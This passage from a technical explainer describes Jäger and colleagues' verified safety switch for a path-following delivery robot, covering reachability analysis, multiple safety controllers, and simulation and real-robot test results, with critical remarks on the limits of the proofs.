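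The second stage uses reachability analysis to extend the region separately for each narrow range of curvatures. The software starts with the whole state space as a single cell and follows all the cell's states under the safety controller for up to 3.5 seconds. If they stay within 1 m of the path and are all inside the ellipse at the same moment, the software adds the cell to the region for that range. Otherwise it splits the cell and checks the smaller cells, up to a set number of splits. This resembles the return to an ellipsoid in the 2014 design, but the software checks whole cells before the robot moves.

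Jäger and colleagues limit the wrapping effect with Taylor models, whose polynomials express each current state in terms of the starting state. In the earlier example of the rotating square, a Taylor model would track where each corner came from, so after a full turn the square would return to almost its original size. Checking one safety controller still took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

While the robot drives, the module estimates the range of curvatures the robot will meet during a recovery. A state counts as recoverable only if it lies in the region for every curvature in that range. On the tilting track, a module given the tilt would use the region of area 311, while a module without it would use the overlap of the two regions, which has an area of 267.

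Jäger and colleagues claim that the overlap also keeps the robot safe if the curvature changes during a recovery. This holds for the tilting cart but not in general, because each proof covers only one range of curvatures. Kloos and Majumdar's two controllers, for example, each bring the machine to rest from any state, but alternating between them drives it away. A complete proof would have to let the curvature change while the software follows the cell.

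### More than one safety controller

The design can also use several safety controllers, each with its own set of regions. The complex controller may continue if at least one safety controller could recover from the predicted state. The module records which one, and that controller takes over if the next command fails the check.

During a recovery, the module may switch to a safety controller with a shorter maximum recovery time once the predicted state lies in that controller's region. It never switches to one with a longer time, so the number of switches is limited. The complex controller resumes control when the state is well inside the ellipse.

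For the robot, Jäger and colleagues compared 24 settings of a standard controller that steers towards a point further along the path, and kept two. The setting that drives at 1 m/s can recover from more states, with 752 safe cells at every curvature, while the one that drives at 1.5 m/s has 664.

They first tested the switch in simulations that used the same equations as the proof. In each of 4,000 runs, they reversed the complex controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path, although the module predicted only one 0.05-second period ahead. The switch came at an average distance of 0.39 m from the path with only the faster safety controller and 0.44 m with both, so the second controller gave the complex controller about 12 per cent more room.

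### From the equations to the pavement

On the real robot, predicting one period ahead was not nearly enough. Jäger and colleagues drove it around circles of three sizes at 1 m/s, injected steering faults and varied how far ahead the module predicted. The table shows the robot's largest distance from the path in metres; the limit was 1 m.

| Prediction | Slower safety controller | Faster safety controller | Both |
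|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The equations assume that the wheels never slip and that the robot reaches a commanded speed instantly. Jäger and colleagues say a future proof should include wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits. For now, the longer prediction is a margin they found by experiment. It worked on these circles, but the proof does not show that it would work on wet leaves or with a heavier parcel.

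Using both safety controllers made the result slightly worse at 0.5 seconds. The robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 recoveries, but never did so with either controller alone. The violations happened when the module switched directly to the faster controller during a recovery. This switch is safe in the equations, but on the real robot the larger region left less room for the model's errors.

The module estimates curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path, which is another source of error. Noise in the data causes unnecessary switches when the module uses few points, but with many points it can underestimate a sharp bend and choose a region that is too large. Jäger and colleagues used the larger number of points on the real robot, so the safety argument assumes that no bend was sharper than the estimate.

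They then used the switch with a neural network controller trained by *behaviour cloning*, which here meant imitating the recorded commands of a person driving the robot by hand. The module predicted 0.6 seconds ahead, between the prediction time that had failed on the circles and the one that had worked. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. The safety controllers acted about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, not counting switches at the start and end that the team attributed to breaks in the path data.

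Three runs are weak evidence of safety, particularly because Jäger and colleagues report no runs without the switch, and the network might have stayed within 1 m by itself. The runs are better evidence that the switch is not too conservative, since a competent network kept control nearly all the time.

Over 81,749 decisions on the circles, the module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control period. The robot's 35-watt Intel Core i7 is far more powerful than the microcontrollers in some of the earlier timing tests. The longest measured time is almost 150 times the average and is not a proven bound. Jäger and colleagues have not explained the difference and propose a formal timing analysis.
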